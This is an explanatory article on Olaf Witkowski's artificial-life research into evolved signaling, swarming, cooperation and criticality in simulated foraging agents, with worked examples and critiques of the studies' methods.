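# Olaf Witkowski's research on emergent communication and collective intelligence in agents

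## Background: artificial life, signals and swarms

Olaf Witkowski is a researcher in artificial life, a field that studies living systems by building simplified versions of them, mostly in software. He simulates populations of agents, individuals that sense their surroundings and act on them, and asks how they come to communicate and act as a group without central control. His best-known study, written with Takashi Ikegami and published in PLoS ONE in 2016, describes agents that cannot sense food but evolve to find it in swarms by listening to one another's signals.

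A signal here is any output of one agent that others can sense. Researchers call communication emergent when its signals get their use and effect through evolution or learning, without a designer specifying them in advance. Collective intelligence, the other theme of Witkowski's work, is a group's ability to solve problems that its members solve less well, or not at all, alone.

### Career

Witkowski earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of Tokyo under Ikegami. He worked on collective intelligence and neuroevolution, the training of neural networks by simulated evolution, according to his profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Earth-Life Science Institute in Tokyo, according to his biography on the *Research Architect* page of YHouse, a New York nonprofit he co-founded. The Institute for Advanced Study's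 *Olaf Witkowski* page lists seven terms as a visitor in Princeton. He now directs Cross Labs, a research institute in Kyoto that the company Cross Compass founded in 2019, according to Cross Labs.

Sources differ on whether Witkowski is vice president or president of the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL), the field's professional society. He was probably vice president first and president later. His PhilPeople profile, which lists him as vice president, mentions an event of 2021, so it dates from that year or later. By 2023 he was president, according to the host of *Simulating Evolution*, a Lux Capital podcast episode from that year. The exact date of the change is uncertain because ISAL's election notices name board members but not officers. According to one of these notices, he held a four-year board seat through October 2023, so that term began in late 2019. ISAL (2024)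 announced his re-election. His new term runs from November 2023 to October 2027, according to *Elected in the Board of Directors of ISAL* (2024), a notice on the website of Manuel Baltieri, who was elected in the same round. Witkowski also chaired the field's main conference in Kyoto in October 2025, according to the list of organizers at ALife 2025 (2025).

In the podcast, Witkowski traced his interest in this research to collecting languages as a child. He wants to know which features of communication would reappear if evolution started over. Researchers can rerun evolution in a simulation as often as they like, which is impossible on Earth.

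### Artificial life as a method

Witkowski defines artificial life as "life as it could be, as opposed to life as we know it". He told Lux Capital that its practitioners are mostly builders, who try to reproduce some property of living things in a model they can experiment with. Most of these models are software, but some use chemistry or electronics.

A standard small example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It is a grid of cells, each on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on; a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are; every other cell is off at the next step. These rules produce gliders, patterns of five cells that reappear one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The gliders travel even though none of the rules is about movement. A glider usually breaks up if it runs into other cells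 that are on.

Gliders cannot evolve because they do not produce offspring that differ slightly from them. Programs in Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s, could evolve. They copied themselves inside a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and competed for space. Witkowski's simulations also involve evolution.

A study of this kind starts with a minimal world containing only a space, a resource, and some agents with sensors and a way to move. The modeler lets the agents reproduce, with small inherited changes, until a new behavior appears. The modeler then intervenes, which makes the study an experiment. One can remove the food, or mute every agent at once to see whether the swarm holds together, which nobody can do with a flock of starlings. In the 2016 model, the swarm falls apart when its agents are muted.

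In *Emergence of Swarming Behavior*, Witkowski and Ikegami (2016) give two practical reasons for using simulations. Experiments with real animals are costly to repeat, and swarming evolves too slowly for anyone to watch. A simulation also leaves a complete record. In an ELSI Origins Network post about the model, *Modeling the emergence of signal-based collective behavior*, Witkowski added that a modeler can fully compute the flow of information between individuals, which most field biologists cannot do.

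If swarming evolves in a simulated world that contains a hidden resource, a signaling channel, heritable controllers and nothing else of note, then those conditions are sufficient for swarming. One such run is enough to refute the claim that swarms need a leader, a built-in attraction between members, or predators.

Several different sets of conditions may each be enough to produce swarming, so a simulation that produces swarms does not show that starlings or midges came to swarm in the same way. Two simulations that produce swarms for different reasons also do not contradict each other. Choosing between them for a given species requires evidence about what its members can sense, what kills them, and whether they still group when food is easy to find.

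A second, less obvious limit is that the finding applies to all the model's conditions together, including settings the modeler thought unimportant, such as how fast the agents can turn. Witkowski and Ikegami say their model helps to show the "minimal conditions" for swarming, which is a stronger claim than that the conditions are sufficient. Supporting it requires removing each condition in turn and finding that swarming fails every time. Even then, the result would apply only to this model, since swarming might occur in a different model without one of those conditions.

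### Boids, and what fixed rules leave out

Most simulated swarms do not evolve at all. They descend from boids, a flocking model that the computer scientist Craig Reynolds published in 1987. Each boid, a simulated bird, follows three rules:

- Alignment: turn toward the average direction in which the neighbors are moving.
- Cohesion: turn toward the average position of the neighbors.
- Separation: move away from neighbors that are too close.

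Each rule has its own weight and its own range, which determines which boids count as neighbors. At every step the program adds the three weighted corrections to the boid's velocity, keeps its speed between a minimum and a maximum, and moves it. For example, a boid might be flying north while its neighbors head northeast on average, with most of them to its west and one almost touching it on the east side. Alignment turns it east, while cohesion and separation turn it west, so its direction depends on the weights. When every boid follows these rules, the result looks much like a flock, though no boid has any information about the flock as a whole.

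Many variants followed. Witkowski and Ikegami mention one by Vicsek, in which particles move at constant speed in the average direction of their neighbors, with random noise. They also mention one by Mataric that combines six basic behaviors, including following, dispersion and homing. In other variants, the group has fixed leaders, or a few members have information the rest lack.

Models like Reynolds's boids explain how a flock holds together when its members follow certain rules, but not why the members would follow them. A boid stays near its neighbors because Reynolds wrote that rule, and it would do so even if staying near them harmed it. Biologists have proposed many advantages of swarming, including easier mating, a good setting for learning, shared search for food, safety from predators, and, for fish, energy saved through reduced drag. A boids program produces the same flock whichever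 of these is true, so it cannot help us choose among them.

In the ELSI Origins Network post, Witkowski called the literature of the previous twenty years "saturated" with models that rely on static rules or imposed leaders. That is a little hard on researchers who were mostly studying the mechanics of flocking, but he is right that fixed rules can't explain why swarming evolves. To explain that, a model has to let agents that swarm compete with agents that don't, and the outcome has to depend on how well each kind does.

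### Evolving a controller

For behavior to evolve, agents must be able to inherit it, and it must be able to change by small amounts. The usual solution, from evolutionary robotics, is to give each agent a neural controller, a small artificial neural network that turns its sensor readings into movement and, in some models, signals. Each connection in the network has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The list of weights serves as the agent's genes.

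A toy example, much simpler than anything in Witkowski's papers, shows how this works. An agent has two sensors, which measure how loud the signals are on its left and right on a scale from 0 to 1. Its one output controls steering, where 0 means hard left, 0.5 straight ahead and 1 hard right. The controller multiplies each reading by its weight, adds the results to get x, and converts x to an output between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

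A parent whose weights are both zero always goes straight, because x is 0 and the output is 0.5 whatever it hears. Its offspring inherit these weights, but with copying errors. If one offspring has a weight of 0.05 on its right-hand sensor, a loud signal on its right produces an output of about 0.512, and the offspring veers very slightly toward the sound. A sibling with a weight of −0.05 on that sensor has an output of 0.488 for the same signal and veers away.

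Suppose that signaling agents tend to be near food. Selection can then lead agents to approach signals without anyone writing a rule that tells them to. The first offspring will eat slightly more often than its sibling and, on average, leave more copies of itself, each with small copying errors. After forty favorable steps of this size, the weight is about 2, and a loud signal on the right gives an output of 0.88, a sharp turn toward it. Selection can push the weight on the left-hand sensor to about −2 in the same way, so that a loud signal on the left gives 0.12, a sharp turn to the left.

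A genetic algorithm is a program that runs this cycle of inheritance, mutation and selection. The textbook version scores every individual on a fitness function, copies the best ones with mutations, discards the rest and starts the next generation. The 2016 model uses an asynchronous genetic algorithm, which has no separate generations. Agents reproduce whenever they have saved enough energy and die whenever they run out. Its controllers have 290 weights, compared with two in the toy, so nobody can predict the behavior by reading the genes, and the modeler has to run experiments to find out what has evolved.

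### The puzzle of costly signals

The toy case assumed that agents near food give off signals, but it didn't explain why they would, given that signaling usually puts the signaler at some disadvantage. In Witkowski and Ikegami's 2016 model, an agent signaling at full strength uses 0.001 units of energy per time step, a tenth of what it uses to move. At that base rate, an agent that signaled at full strength for the maximum lifespan of 5,000 steps would use 5 units, more than half of the 8 units a parent loses when it produces an offspring.

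Signaling benefits the listeners but burdens the sender. A mutant that listens but stays silent, called a freerider, therefore seems sure to outcompete agents that signal.

An example with invented numbers shows how selection can remove signals that benefit a whole group. Ten foragers share an area. Each signal helps all ten stay near food, which gives each of them, including the sender, 0.02 units of energy. Sending it uses 0.05 units. If all ten signal, each gains 0.20 and uses 0.05, for a net gain of 0.15. If one stops signaling, it still gains 0.18 from the other nine's signals and uses no energy on signaling. It now does better than before and better than its neighbors, so it leaves more offspring and silence spreads. Once all are silent, none of them gains any energy from signals.

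Whether signaling lasts therefore depends mainly on how much an agent gains from its own signal. In the example, it gains 0.02 but loses 0.05 by signaling. If the crowd it attracted helped the sender in particular to stay with the food, and this benefit exceeded 0.05, a silent mutant would do worse than the signalers and signaling could last. The main exception is when the listeners are mostly close relatives of the sender. They tend to carry the same genes for signaling, so a benefit to them can preserve those genes even when the sender loses more than it gains.

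For signaling to persist, listeners must benefit too. If approaching a signal does not benefit them on average, selection favors agents that ignore it, and senders then get no response that rewards signaling. This makes it hard for signaling to start, because neither sending nor responding is useful without the other. Neural controllers ease the problem somewhat. If their signal output always lies between 0 and 1, agents with random weights emit signals of some strength from the beginning, so selection can act on any tendency to respond.

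Earlier models had dealt with parts of this problem. Colin Torney and colleagues (2011) studied foragers that can call others to a food source, and found that calling can persist even though it disadvantages the caller, because a group tracks a moving resource better than a lone forager does. This addresses why foragers signal, but not why others respond, because, as Witkowski and Ikegami point out, the program itself makes individuals turn toward those that signal. Randal Olson and colleagues (2013) let the grouping behavior itself evolve, but under pressure from predators and without signals. Their simulated predators have more trouble catching prey when many are in view at once, and this confusion was enough for the prey to evolve swarming.

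In Witkowski and Ikegami's world, agents approach a signal only if their weights have evolved to make them do so, and they gain energy only by being close to food. The world has no built-in turning rule and no predator.

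## The 2016 experiment: foragers that evolved to swarm by signaling

### The world and the agents

Witkowski and Ikegami put 200 agents at random positions in a cube 600 units on a side. The cube wraps around, so an agent that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. Agents move 1 unit per time step and can steer but not change speed. The cube contains one food source, or several in some runs. Agents can't sense the food or their own energy level.

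The agents can sense only one another's signals. Each agent has six detectors, on its front, rear, left, right, top and bottom. When another agent within 100 units signals, the detector facing it most directly picks up the signal, which weakens with distance. Each detector adds up the signals it receives and scales the total to between 0 and 1. A sphere with a radius of 100 units fills about 2% of the cube, so an agent in a randomly scattered population of 200 would have about four others in range.

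The six readings go to a layer of 10 hidden neurons, which drive three outputs. Two outputs turn the agent, one up or down and one left or right, and the third is the signal it emits. Ten context neurons receive the hidden layer's activity and feed it back, which gives the agent a short memory. Each genotype has 290 connection weights: 60 from the detectors to the hidden neurons, 100 from the hidden to the context neurons, 100 back, and 30 from the hidden neurons to the outputs.

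The simulation then repeats a short cycle:

1. Each controller converts its readings into a turn and a signal, and the agent moves.
2. The agent loses 0.01 units of energy for moving and 0.001 times its signal for signaling. It gains a reward that is inversely proportional to its distance from the food, up to 1 unit per step.
3. An agent that reaches 10 units produces a copy of itself with mutations. The parent loses 8 units and the newborn starts with 2.
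4. Agents that run out of energy or pass 5,000 steps of age disappear.

Mutation affects 5% of the weights, about 14 or 15 per newborn, and shifts each by at most 0.05. The food moves to a new random place every 5,000 steps. That is also an agent's maximum lifespan, so its descendants would gain nothing from knowing where the food was and can only inherit a way of searching.

Newborns appear at random positions. When Witkowski and Ikegami tried placing them beside their parents instead, families near the food multiplied so fast that the population exploded, since an agent right next to the food could gain 8 units in about nine steps. Such families would also have looked like swarms even if their members did nothing to stay together. With random placement, a cluster can form only if agents that start out apart come together, or at least stay together once they meet. Neighbors are also no more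 likely to be close relatives than any other two agents, so helping relatives is a poor explanation for why agents in this model spend energy on signaling.

### The energy budget

A newborn starts with 2.0 units of energy and uses 0.01 per step to move, so it lasts 200 steps if it gets no food and stays silent. If it signals at full strength, it uses 0.011 per step and lasts about 182. The evolved agents mostly signaled at strengths between 0.2 and 0.5, which takes 2% to 5% as much energy as moving and would let an unfed newborn last 190 to 196 steps.

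These figures assume a cost multiplier of 1, but the program adjusts the multiplier to keep the population near 200. It multiplies costs by 1.0001 when there are more than 250 agents and divides them by 1.01 when there are fewer than 150. If it does so at every step, costs take about 6,900 steps to double but only 70 to halve, so a shrinking population gets help quickly. The adjustment also prevents good foraging from making the population grow indefinitely, so an agent's genes spread only if it does better than the other agents.

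Anyone rebuilding the model would have to resolve some contradictions in the paper. The text says the weights lie between 0 and 1, but the parameter table gives −1 to 1. The table must be right, because without negative weights no output could fall below 0.5, and most signals did. The table also lists a "reproduction radius" of 10, which is hard to reconcile with random placement, and a minimum population of 100, while the text gives 50. The energy formula contains a minus sign that would make signaling save energy. This is probably a misprint, since silent agents later turn out to have an advantage. The paper doesn't give the size of the food reward, so one cannot calculate how close to the food an agent must be to gain as much energy as it uses.

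### Signals on and signals off

At first, the agents wandered at random. By step 200,000 of a typical run, they had formed a loose, fast-changing swarm, which Witkowski and Ikegami compare to mosquitoes or midges. Agents at the edge often left and came back. By step 20 million, the swarm had become a compact ball around the food.

The researchers measured swarming by counting each agent's neighbors within 100 units. They averaged 10 runs with signals and 10 without, each a million steps long. The average count rose steeply at around step 100,000 in the runs with signals but stayed low in the others. In one run that they show separately, the swarm became dense only at around step 400,000, so the timing varies a good deal.

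They also tested evolved agents in a world where every agent received an equal share of food wherever it was. These agents kept swarming, while unevolved agents in the same world never started. Swarming therefore needs food near particular places to evolve in this model, but evolved agents continue to swarm without it. Muting the evolved agents broke up the swarm at once, and it re-formed only after the signals came back.

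Swarming also brought agents closer to food. With signals, their distance from the food fell between steps 100,000 and 200,000 and then fluctuated between roughly 50 and 300 units. Without signals, it stayed at around 400. The paper describes the 50-unit value inconsistently, as the distance of the closest agents in the text but as a population average in the figure caption.

Two random points in a cube of this size are about 397 units apart on average, ignoring wraparound (calculated here, not taken from the paper). This suggests that the silent agents did no better than chance. With wraparound, the average is only about 288. Witkowski and Ikegami do not specify which distance they used, but they probably ignored wraparound, because silent agents have no obvious reason to end up farther from food than chance would put them.

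A reader of Witkowski's ELSI Origins Network post noticed that the flock in his video was well formed but did not settle on the food, and asked whether it needed more generations. Witkowski replied with a link to the paper. The three stages described there suggest that the reader was right, because a moving swarm appears long before the compact ball. In the post, Witkowski wrote that swarms take "a few dozens of generations" to appear, and that he was most surprised by how much better they made agents at reaching food and staying there.

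### How spinning keeps a swarm together

An agent that cannot stop can still stay near one place by turning sharply. If it moves one unit per step and turns 60 degrees each time, it traces a hexagon and never gets more than 2 units from where it started, whereas flying straight would take it 100 units away in 100 steps.

Witkowski and Ikegami fed the evolved controllers a range of signal strengths through the front detector and recorded the turning output. In almost every swarming agent, a stronger signal produced a faster turn, while non-swarming agents had no common pattern. A swarming agent travels when its surroundings are quiet and spins when they are loud, which keeps it near the agents it hears. The researchers compare this to *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that swims forward when its two flagella beat in time and rotates when they do not. In trials where they limited the agents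 to slower turns, this kind of swarming never evolved.

Spinning near others helps an agent find food because agents near food live longer and so tend to gather there. A newcomer that passes such a crowd hears a strong signal, starts to spin, and stays near the food. Its own signal then makes the place louder for the next agent. A crowd that forms far from food gains little energy, and its members starve. Differences in survival therefore explain part of what looks like navigation. They can't explain all of it, because survival also depended on food in the silent runs, yet those agents stayed about 400 units away from it. Without any input, they couldn't tell a good place to spin from a bad one.

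### Does the signal carry information about food?

The sender cannot sense food, so its signal cannot directly indicate food. The signal can depend only on what the sender hears and has recently heard, so at most it could convey how crowded the area is, and a crowd is indirect evidence of food. Alternatively, the strength of the signal may convey nothing, and agents may respond only to how many others are nearby.

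The on/off comparison can't distinguish these possibilities, because muting every agent removes both the evidence that neighbors are present and any variation in their signals. A better test would fix every agent's signal at a constant value, say 0.35. If the agents still swarmed, a signal that only marks presence would be enough for swarming. A second test would keep the signals but scramble their directions, to see whether agents steer toward a sound or just spin when it is loud.

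Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, ran the scrambled-direction test on a related task. He evolved pairs of simulated robots that had to find a patch of food, which they could detect only when on top of it. Each robot could send a one-bit signal, and the other could tell where it came from. He then tested the best robots from each of three runs in 100 new trials. Scores are the share of time spent on food:

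| Evolved strategy | Signals while on food | Signals while off food | Normal score | Signal off | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am on the food" | 96% of steps | 1% | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Beacon, on almost all the time | 83% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| No signal | 0% | 0% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The two signaling pairs did equally well, and both did worse with the signal off, although only one pair's signal meant food. An on/off test alone would have shown that both pairs used the signal, but not what it conveyed. Witkowski and Ikegami's agents are more like the beacon pair, since they signal all the time and cannot detect when they are on food.

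Montes-Gonzalez also warns that a controller used to near-constant input may malfunction when that input disappears, whatever information it carried. This weakens one piece of the 2016 evidence, the immediate breakup of muted swarms, but not the comparison with agents that evolved in silence from the start. When Montes-Gonzalez gave his robots a compass pointing to the food, signaling died out, so the 2016 agents' inability to sense food may well be essential to the result. Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues showed in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) that agents can also form groups by sight, without signals.

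### Transfer entropy and changing leaders

Witkowski and Ikegami also wanted to know who follows whom. They used transfer entropy, a measure that Schreiber proposed in *Measuring Information Transfer*. It captures how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next move, beyond what the second agent's own past already reveals. The transfer entropy from X to Y is

T(X→Y) = H(Y now | Y's past) − H(Y now | Y's past, X's past)

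Here H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the vertical bar means "given". For a variable whose possible values have probabilities p, H is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits.

Suppose that X turns left or right at random at every step, and Y copies each turn one step later. Y's own past doesn't help predict its next turn, so the first term is 1 bit. X's last turn fully determines Y's next one, so the second term is 0 and T(X→Y) is 1 bit. T(Y→X) is 0, because nothing Y has done helps predict X's next turn. If Y copies correctly only nine times out of ten, T(X→Y) falls to about 0.53 bits.

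The researchers applied the measure to the agents' velocities. Transfer entropy into an agent from its neighbors rose quickly when signals were on and stayed low when they were off. They call this an average, but their formula adds up the neighbors' contributions without dividing by the number of neighbors. If they calculated it that way, some of the rise is due to swarming agents having more neighbors.

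To study leadership, Witkowski and Ikegami plotted the transfer entropy from each agent to its neighbors. Between steps 47,500 and 54,500 of one run, the transfer entropy came in bursts, each from a different agent. They interpret this as a continual change of leaders. Some change was inevitable, since the plot covers 7,000 steps and no agent lives longer than 5,000. The plot also ends well before step 100,000, when neighbor counts typically began to rise sharply, so it may not describe a mature swarm.

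A burst also may not indicate leadership. Pang and Wang (2025), in *Quantifying Influence and Information Transfer in a Modified Vicsek Model*, simulated particles whose influence on one another they could set exactly. Adding noise to an influencer's movement raised the transfer entropy from it, even though its interaction strength with the follower stayed the same. A burst in the 2016 model could therefore come from an agent that starts to move more erratically. Sattari, Basak and colleagues (2020), in *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion*, found transfer entropy from followers to leaders even when the followers had no effect on the leaders. This happened when a leader's movement depended on its own past, as it does for agents with context neurons.

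Focusing on the sender's side may also be a mistake. In *Information Transfer in Swarms with Leaders*, Sun, Rossi and colleagues (2014) simulated a swarm in which 15% of the members were hidden leaders. The clearest sign of a leader was that it received less transfer entropy than followers did.

Witkowski and Ikegami report no significance tests. One common check is to shift one of the two records in time, which destroys any real link between them, and measure how much transfer entropy remains by chance. *Synchronization, Collective Oscillations, and Information Flow in Duplex Networks* (2026) uses this method. Another check is to identify leaders in several independent ways. *Emergence and Collapse of Leader-Follower Flocks through Phantom Targets* (2026) simulated flocks of three and used three criteria, including which agent was in front and which had started the flock. The three criteria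 gave the same leader in 79% of cases, against about 11% by chance. The most direct test for the 2016 model would be to mute one supposed leader during a burst and see whether its neighbors change course.

The agents don't swarm without signals, which is good evidence that signaling agents affect one another. The evidence that they take turns leading is suggestive at best.

### The freeriders

To see how freeriders would affect an evolved swarm, Witkowski and Ikegami silenced five randomly chosen agents at the end of a run's training phase. They changed only the weights leading to the agents' signal output, so the agents otherwise behaved as before.

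The silent agents' descendants replaced the entire population in about 200,000 steps, or at least 40 lifetimes. The swarm disappeared along with the signalers. When the researchers let the simulation continue, signaling evolved again after a delay that varied with the random seed.

They describe this takeover in a single run, but it probably wasn't luck. If silence had made no difference to survival, the descendants of five agents out of 200 would have had only about a 2.5% chance of taking over the population. Even such a small saving could also plausibly produce a takeover this fast.

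Average signal strength fell gradually in the five runs that Witkowski and Ikegami plotted, but swarming continued. According to them, silent agents do not take over in every run because ordinary mutations are too small to silence an agent in one step. The population becomes quieter bit by bit, until a swarm that gets any quieter loses out to other swarms. They call this a limited case of group selection, in which groups compete as well as individuals, and leave a detailed analysis to others. They add that freeriders might do more damage in a larger world, where parts of the population could evolve separately and meet later. In *How to Make Swarms Open-Ended?* (2019), they went further and presented the model as an example of selection at several levels.

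Small mutations explain why the decline is slow, but not why it would stop. A slightly quieter agent is a partial freerider, so it should do slightly better than its neighbors, and so should its quieter offspring. Competition between swarms could stop the decline if loud swarms gave rise to more loud swarms. But newborns appear at random positions, so a loud swarm's offspring can end up in any swarm or none.

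Another possible explanation, which the researchers do not discuss, is that mutation keeps pushing quiet agents back toward a signal of 0.5, the average that random weights between −1 and 1 produce. Quieter agents save only a little energy, and the two effects might balance somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. One could test this by letting agents signal without using energy. If signals then settled close to 0.5, it would mean that the energy used in signaling had held them below that level, while mutation had kept them from reaching zero.

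### Genetic drift after swarming

Genetic diversity fell until about the millionth step, then slowly rose once most agents could swarm. Witkowski and Ikegami infer that selection had relaxed because many different sets of weights let an agent swarm adequately, so mutations accumulate without much effect. In the ELSI Origins Network post, Witkowski suggested using the model to study relaxed selection more generally.

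The rise in diversity fits that explanation, but it is unclear how the paper measured diversity. The lowest value was 50 hartleys, where a hartley is a unit of entropy that uses base-10 logarithms. The paper's formula uses the frequencies of whole genotypes and could not give more than about 2.3 hartleys for 200 agents. The researchers may instead have added up the entropy of each weight. The maximum would then be about 203 hartleys, and the population would have kept roughly a quarter of the possible diversity even at its most uniform.

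## Other simulations: cooperation, noise, group size and swarming without signals

### Cooperation among agents that can move

In the 2016 model, an agent that kept silent saved only a little energy. Witkowski and Nathanael Aubert had earlier studied a much stronger temptation to defect in *Pseudo-static cooperators* (2014), where agents gained and lost energy by playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with whoever was nearby. The paper examines how the ability to move affects cooperation.

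In the two-player game, each player either cooperates or defects. A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two cooperators both do better than two defectors. In the many-player version, each choice affects all of a player's neighbors at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cooperating uses 3 units of energy and gives 2 units to each neighbor. In a group of six cooperators, each receives 10 units and uses 3, a net gain of 7. In a group of six defectors, nobody gains anything. A lone cooperator among defectors loses 3 units, while a lone defector among five cooperators gains 10. Cooperators therefore need other cooperators nearby, but defectors also gain the most when surrounded by cooperators.

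The agents had neural controllers like those of the 2016 model, with an extra output that chose between cooperating and defecting. They could also send two separate signals with a range of 50 units. Witkowski and Ikegami, who reviewed the study in 2019, describe three phases. At first, about half the agents cooperated because their weights were random, and the cooperators nearly died out. At around step 50,000, one cluster grew strong enough to survive, and cooperators multiplied quickly. Defectors then invaded the cluster. Sometimes the cooperators escaped; otherwise the cluster collapsed and the cycle began again. Where a cluster survived, the share of cooperators rose and fell at different times in different runs, so averages over many runs hide these swings.

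Witkowski and Aubert also ran a version in which agents could not move. Movement made cooperation harder to start, plausibly because moving defectors can reach a small group before it grows and the group itself can drift apart. It also made established cooperation more stable, plausibly because members of a large cluster can leave when defectors arrive, while a cluster that cannot move can escape only by producing offspring on the side away from the defectors. Cooperators moved faster than defectors, but they circulated inside their clusters, which hardly moved. Witkowski and Ikegami suggest that this circulation may be a way to cope with invasion. Defectors sometimes lived at a cluster's edge on its surplus energy without destroying it.

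The controllers did not use past moves to choose new ones, so an agent could not retaliate against a particular defector. Movement partly makes up for this, because an agent's present neighbors depend on how earlier encounters went. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* (2017) also links movement to cooperation. Many animals live in groups that constantly merge and split, so explanations that rely on stable neighborhoods may not apply to them. Movement can instead bring cooperators together, a process called self-assortment.

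The signals' contribution in the 2014 study is less clear. Witkowski and Ikegami think the signals helped clusters form faster and stay together, though they might also have attracted defectors. The study gives no results for muted agents, which would settle the matter. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026) offers some support for their view. It places simulated players on a 40 × 40 grid, where cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose substantially compared with a population without neighborhoods. Players who keep meeting the same neighbors can settle on local meanings for their signals, which makes it safer to cooperate with those who send the right one. Mobile agents change neighbors more often, so they might find such conventions harder to maintain outside a stable cluster.

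Kinship is another possible explanation. The idea of a cluster "reproducing away" from defectors suggests that newborns in the 2014 study appeared near their parents. If so, many neighbors would have been relatives, which alone would favor cooperation. The 2016 model ruled this out by placing newborns at random.

### Foraging with noisy senses

The agents in the 2016 model had only signals to guide them. In *Critical mass in the emergence of collective intelligence*, Drozd, Witkowski and colleagues (2016) asked whether signaling would still help agents that could also sense food, though poorly. They gave each agent three inputs for the direction of food, with random noise added, alongside its six signal detectors. The cube, movement speed and energy used for signaling were the same as in the signal-only model, but food moved every 1,000 steps instead of every 5,000.

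They compared signaling and silent populations at noise levels of 0, 20 and 40, averaging 10 runs. Without noise, signaling agents obtained slightly less food than silent ones. The comparison excluded the energy used for signaling, so the researchers attribute the difference to the signals themselves, which distract an agent that already knows where the food is. At high noise, signaling agents obtained more food than silent ones.

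Drozd and colleagues conclude that swarms filter out the noise in their members' readings. A group can do this by averaging. Suppose 25 agents each estimate the direction of food, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The error of their average estimate has a standard deviation of 20/√25, or 4 degrees, because errors to the left tend to cancel errors to the right. But if the correlation between any two agents' errors were 0.5, the standard deviation would be about 14 degrees, and adding more agents would barely reduce it.

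This example only illustrates the idea of pooling. The agents don't calculate an average, and a signal is a single number with no direction. An agent's signal could vary with its own reading of the food, which was impossible in the 2016 simulation, and listeners could then benefit from many readings. But the signals might only mark where a crowd is, as they may have done in 2016. Fixing every signal at a constant strength would help distinguish these two possibilities here too.

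The size of the benefit is hard to interpret because the program changes the food reward to keep the population near 500, and Drozd and colleagues measure success by how much food each agent obtains per step. If that figure includes the adjusted reward, a population that forages badly gets richer food, and its score overstates how well it forages. This might explain their odd finding that average fitness rose as they added noise. Measuring how far agents were from food, as in the 2016 study, would avoid the problem.

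### Does group size matter?

The "critical mass" in the title is the idea that a swarm must reach a certain size before it can overcome noise. Testing this idea takes a lot of computing, because 1,000 agents form about a million sender–listener pairs at every step. Drozd and colleagues used the Barnes–Hut method from astrophysics, which treats a distant group of stars as a single object. Their program divides the space into nested cubes and treats all the agents in a small, distant cube as one sender. It does this separately for each detector, because signals from the left and right do not cancel as opposite gravitational pulls do. The new program was a few orders of magnitude faster than the old one.

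They found that small populations did best when signal propagation, roughly how far signals carry, was at middle values, and large populations did best when it was low. They take this as a sign of a critical mass, and suggest that large populations may behave in a qualitatively different way.

A simpler explanation is that a larger population in the same space is denser. If 1,000 agents are scattered at random in the cube, each has on average ten others within about 80 units. With 100 agents, each would need a range of about 173 units to hear as many (calculated here, not taken from the paper). If agents forage best when they hear a certain number of others, the best range will shrink as the population grows, even without a threshold. Showing a critical mass would require keeping the density constant and finding a population size at which foraging suddenly improves.

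Ikegami and other colleagues did keep density constant in a related set of runs, though with boids that follow fixed rules. They used graphics processors to increase the number of boids from 2,048 to 524,288. Witkowski and Ikegami report that behavior changed noticeably once there were more than a few thousand boids. The largest runs produced flocks with long, narrow filaments, and flocks of different shapes and sizes met, broke up and formed new ones. Fluctuations were mainly in velocity in small flocks and in density in large ones.

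Some of this may reflect the larger space that constant density requires. If the space was a cube, its sides grew from 0.5 to about 3.2 units, so the smallest run had no room for a filament one unit long. The runs are good evidence that big flocks can move in ways that small ones don't. But the boids didn't evolve, signal or look for food, so the runs don't show whether big flocks are better at anything, and the resemblance that Witkowski and Ikegami see between these runs and the noise study is only an analogy.

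### Critical dynamics

Witkowski has also studied criticality in a different sense, the boundary between ordered and disordered behavior. In *Evolution Towards Criticality in Ising Neural Agents* (2020), Khajehabdollahi and Witkowski evolved foragers whose controllers follow the Ising model, a physics model of units that are either +1 or −1. A temperature setting determines how randomly the units flip. The network is orderly and predictable at low temperature (subcritical) and close to random at high temperature (supercritical), with the critical point in between. Populations that started supercritical evolved toward the critical point, while subcritical ones stayed subcritical but still became better foragers.

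Later tests gave a more qualified answer. In an early account of the project, *Exploring the Role and Possible Utility of Criticality in Evolutionary Games*, Khajehabdollahi had noticed that selection seemed to pull agents toward the subcritical side, but those populations had started too close to the critical point to be sure. Prosi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamical regime and its importance for evolvability, task performance and generalization*, then started populations at various distances from the critical point, and all of them became or stayed subcritical. Agents that had to slow almost to a stop before eating, a harder task, ended up closer to the critical point than agents that could eat in passing.

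In *When to be critical?* (2023), Khajehabdollahi, Prosi and colleagues got similar results with a second evolutionary algorithm. Criticality helped mainly as a starting point. When they extended the agents' lives from 2,000 to 50,000 steps, all but one of 54 populations that had started near the critical point kept foraging at almost the same rate. Of 54 that had started subcritical, 19 did badly, although some had foraged just as well before the change. These experiments concern the dynamics inside each agent's controller, and the agents in the two later studies compete for food without signaling, so the results do not show that a swarm works best at a critical point.

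### Gathering without signals

In *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025) evolved foragers that could see one another but had no way to signal. Each forager senses its surroundings along a fan of rays. Each ray measures the distance to the nearest object and how much food that object contains or carries. The rays have a limited range, and near objects hide those behind them, so a forager often misses food. It also senses its own food reserves.

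The researchers gave each forager in a shared world a slightly different controller, so they could evaluate many controllers at once. Selection favored the controllers whose foragers ended up with the most food. When the researchers removed all the food patches, the foragers gathered into groups and stayed closer together when their reserves were low. In tests with two foragers, setting the controller's internal activity to the pattern for low reserves made them come together sooner.

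A neighbor that sends no signal can still be indirect evidence of food, but it may also be eating that food. In this model, foragers on the same patch divide the available food equally, whereas in the 2016 model crowding did not reduce anyone's food. The result is more convincing because the foragers gathered despite having to share. However, it concerns aggregation, and foragers that cluster do not necessarily travel together as a flock.

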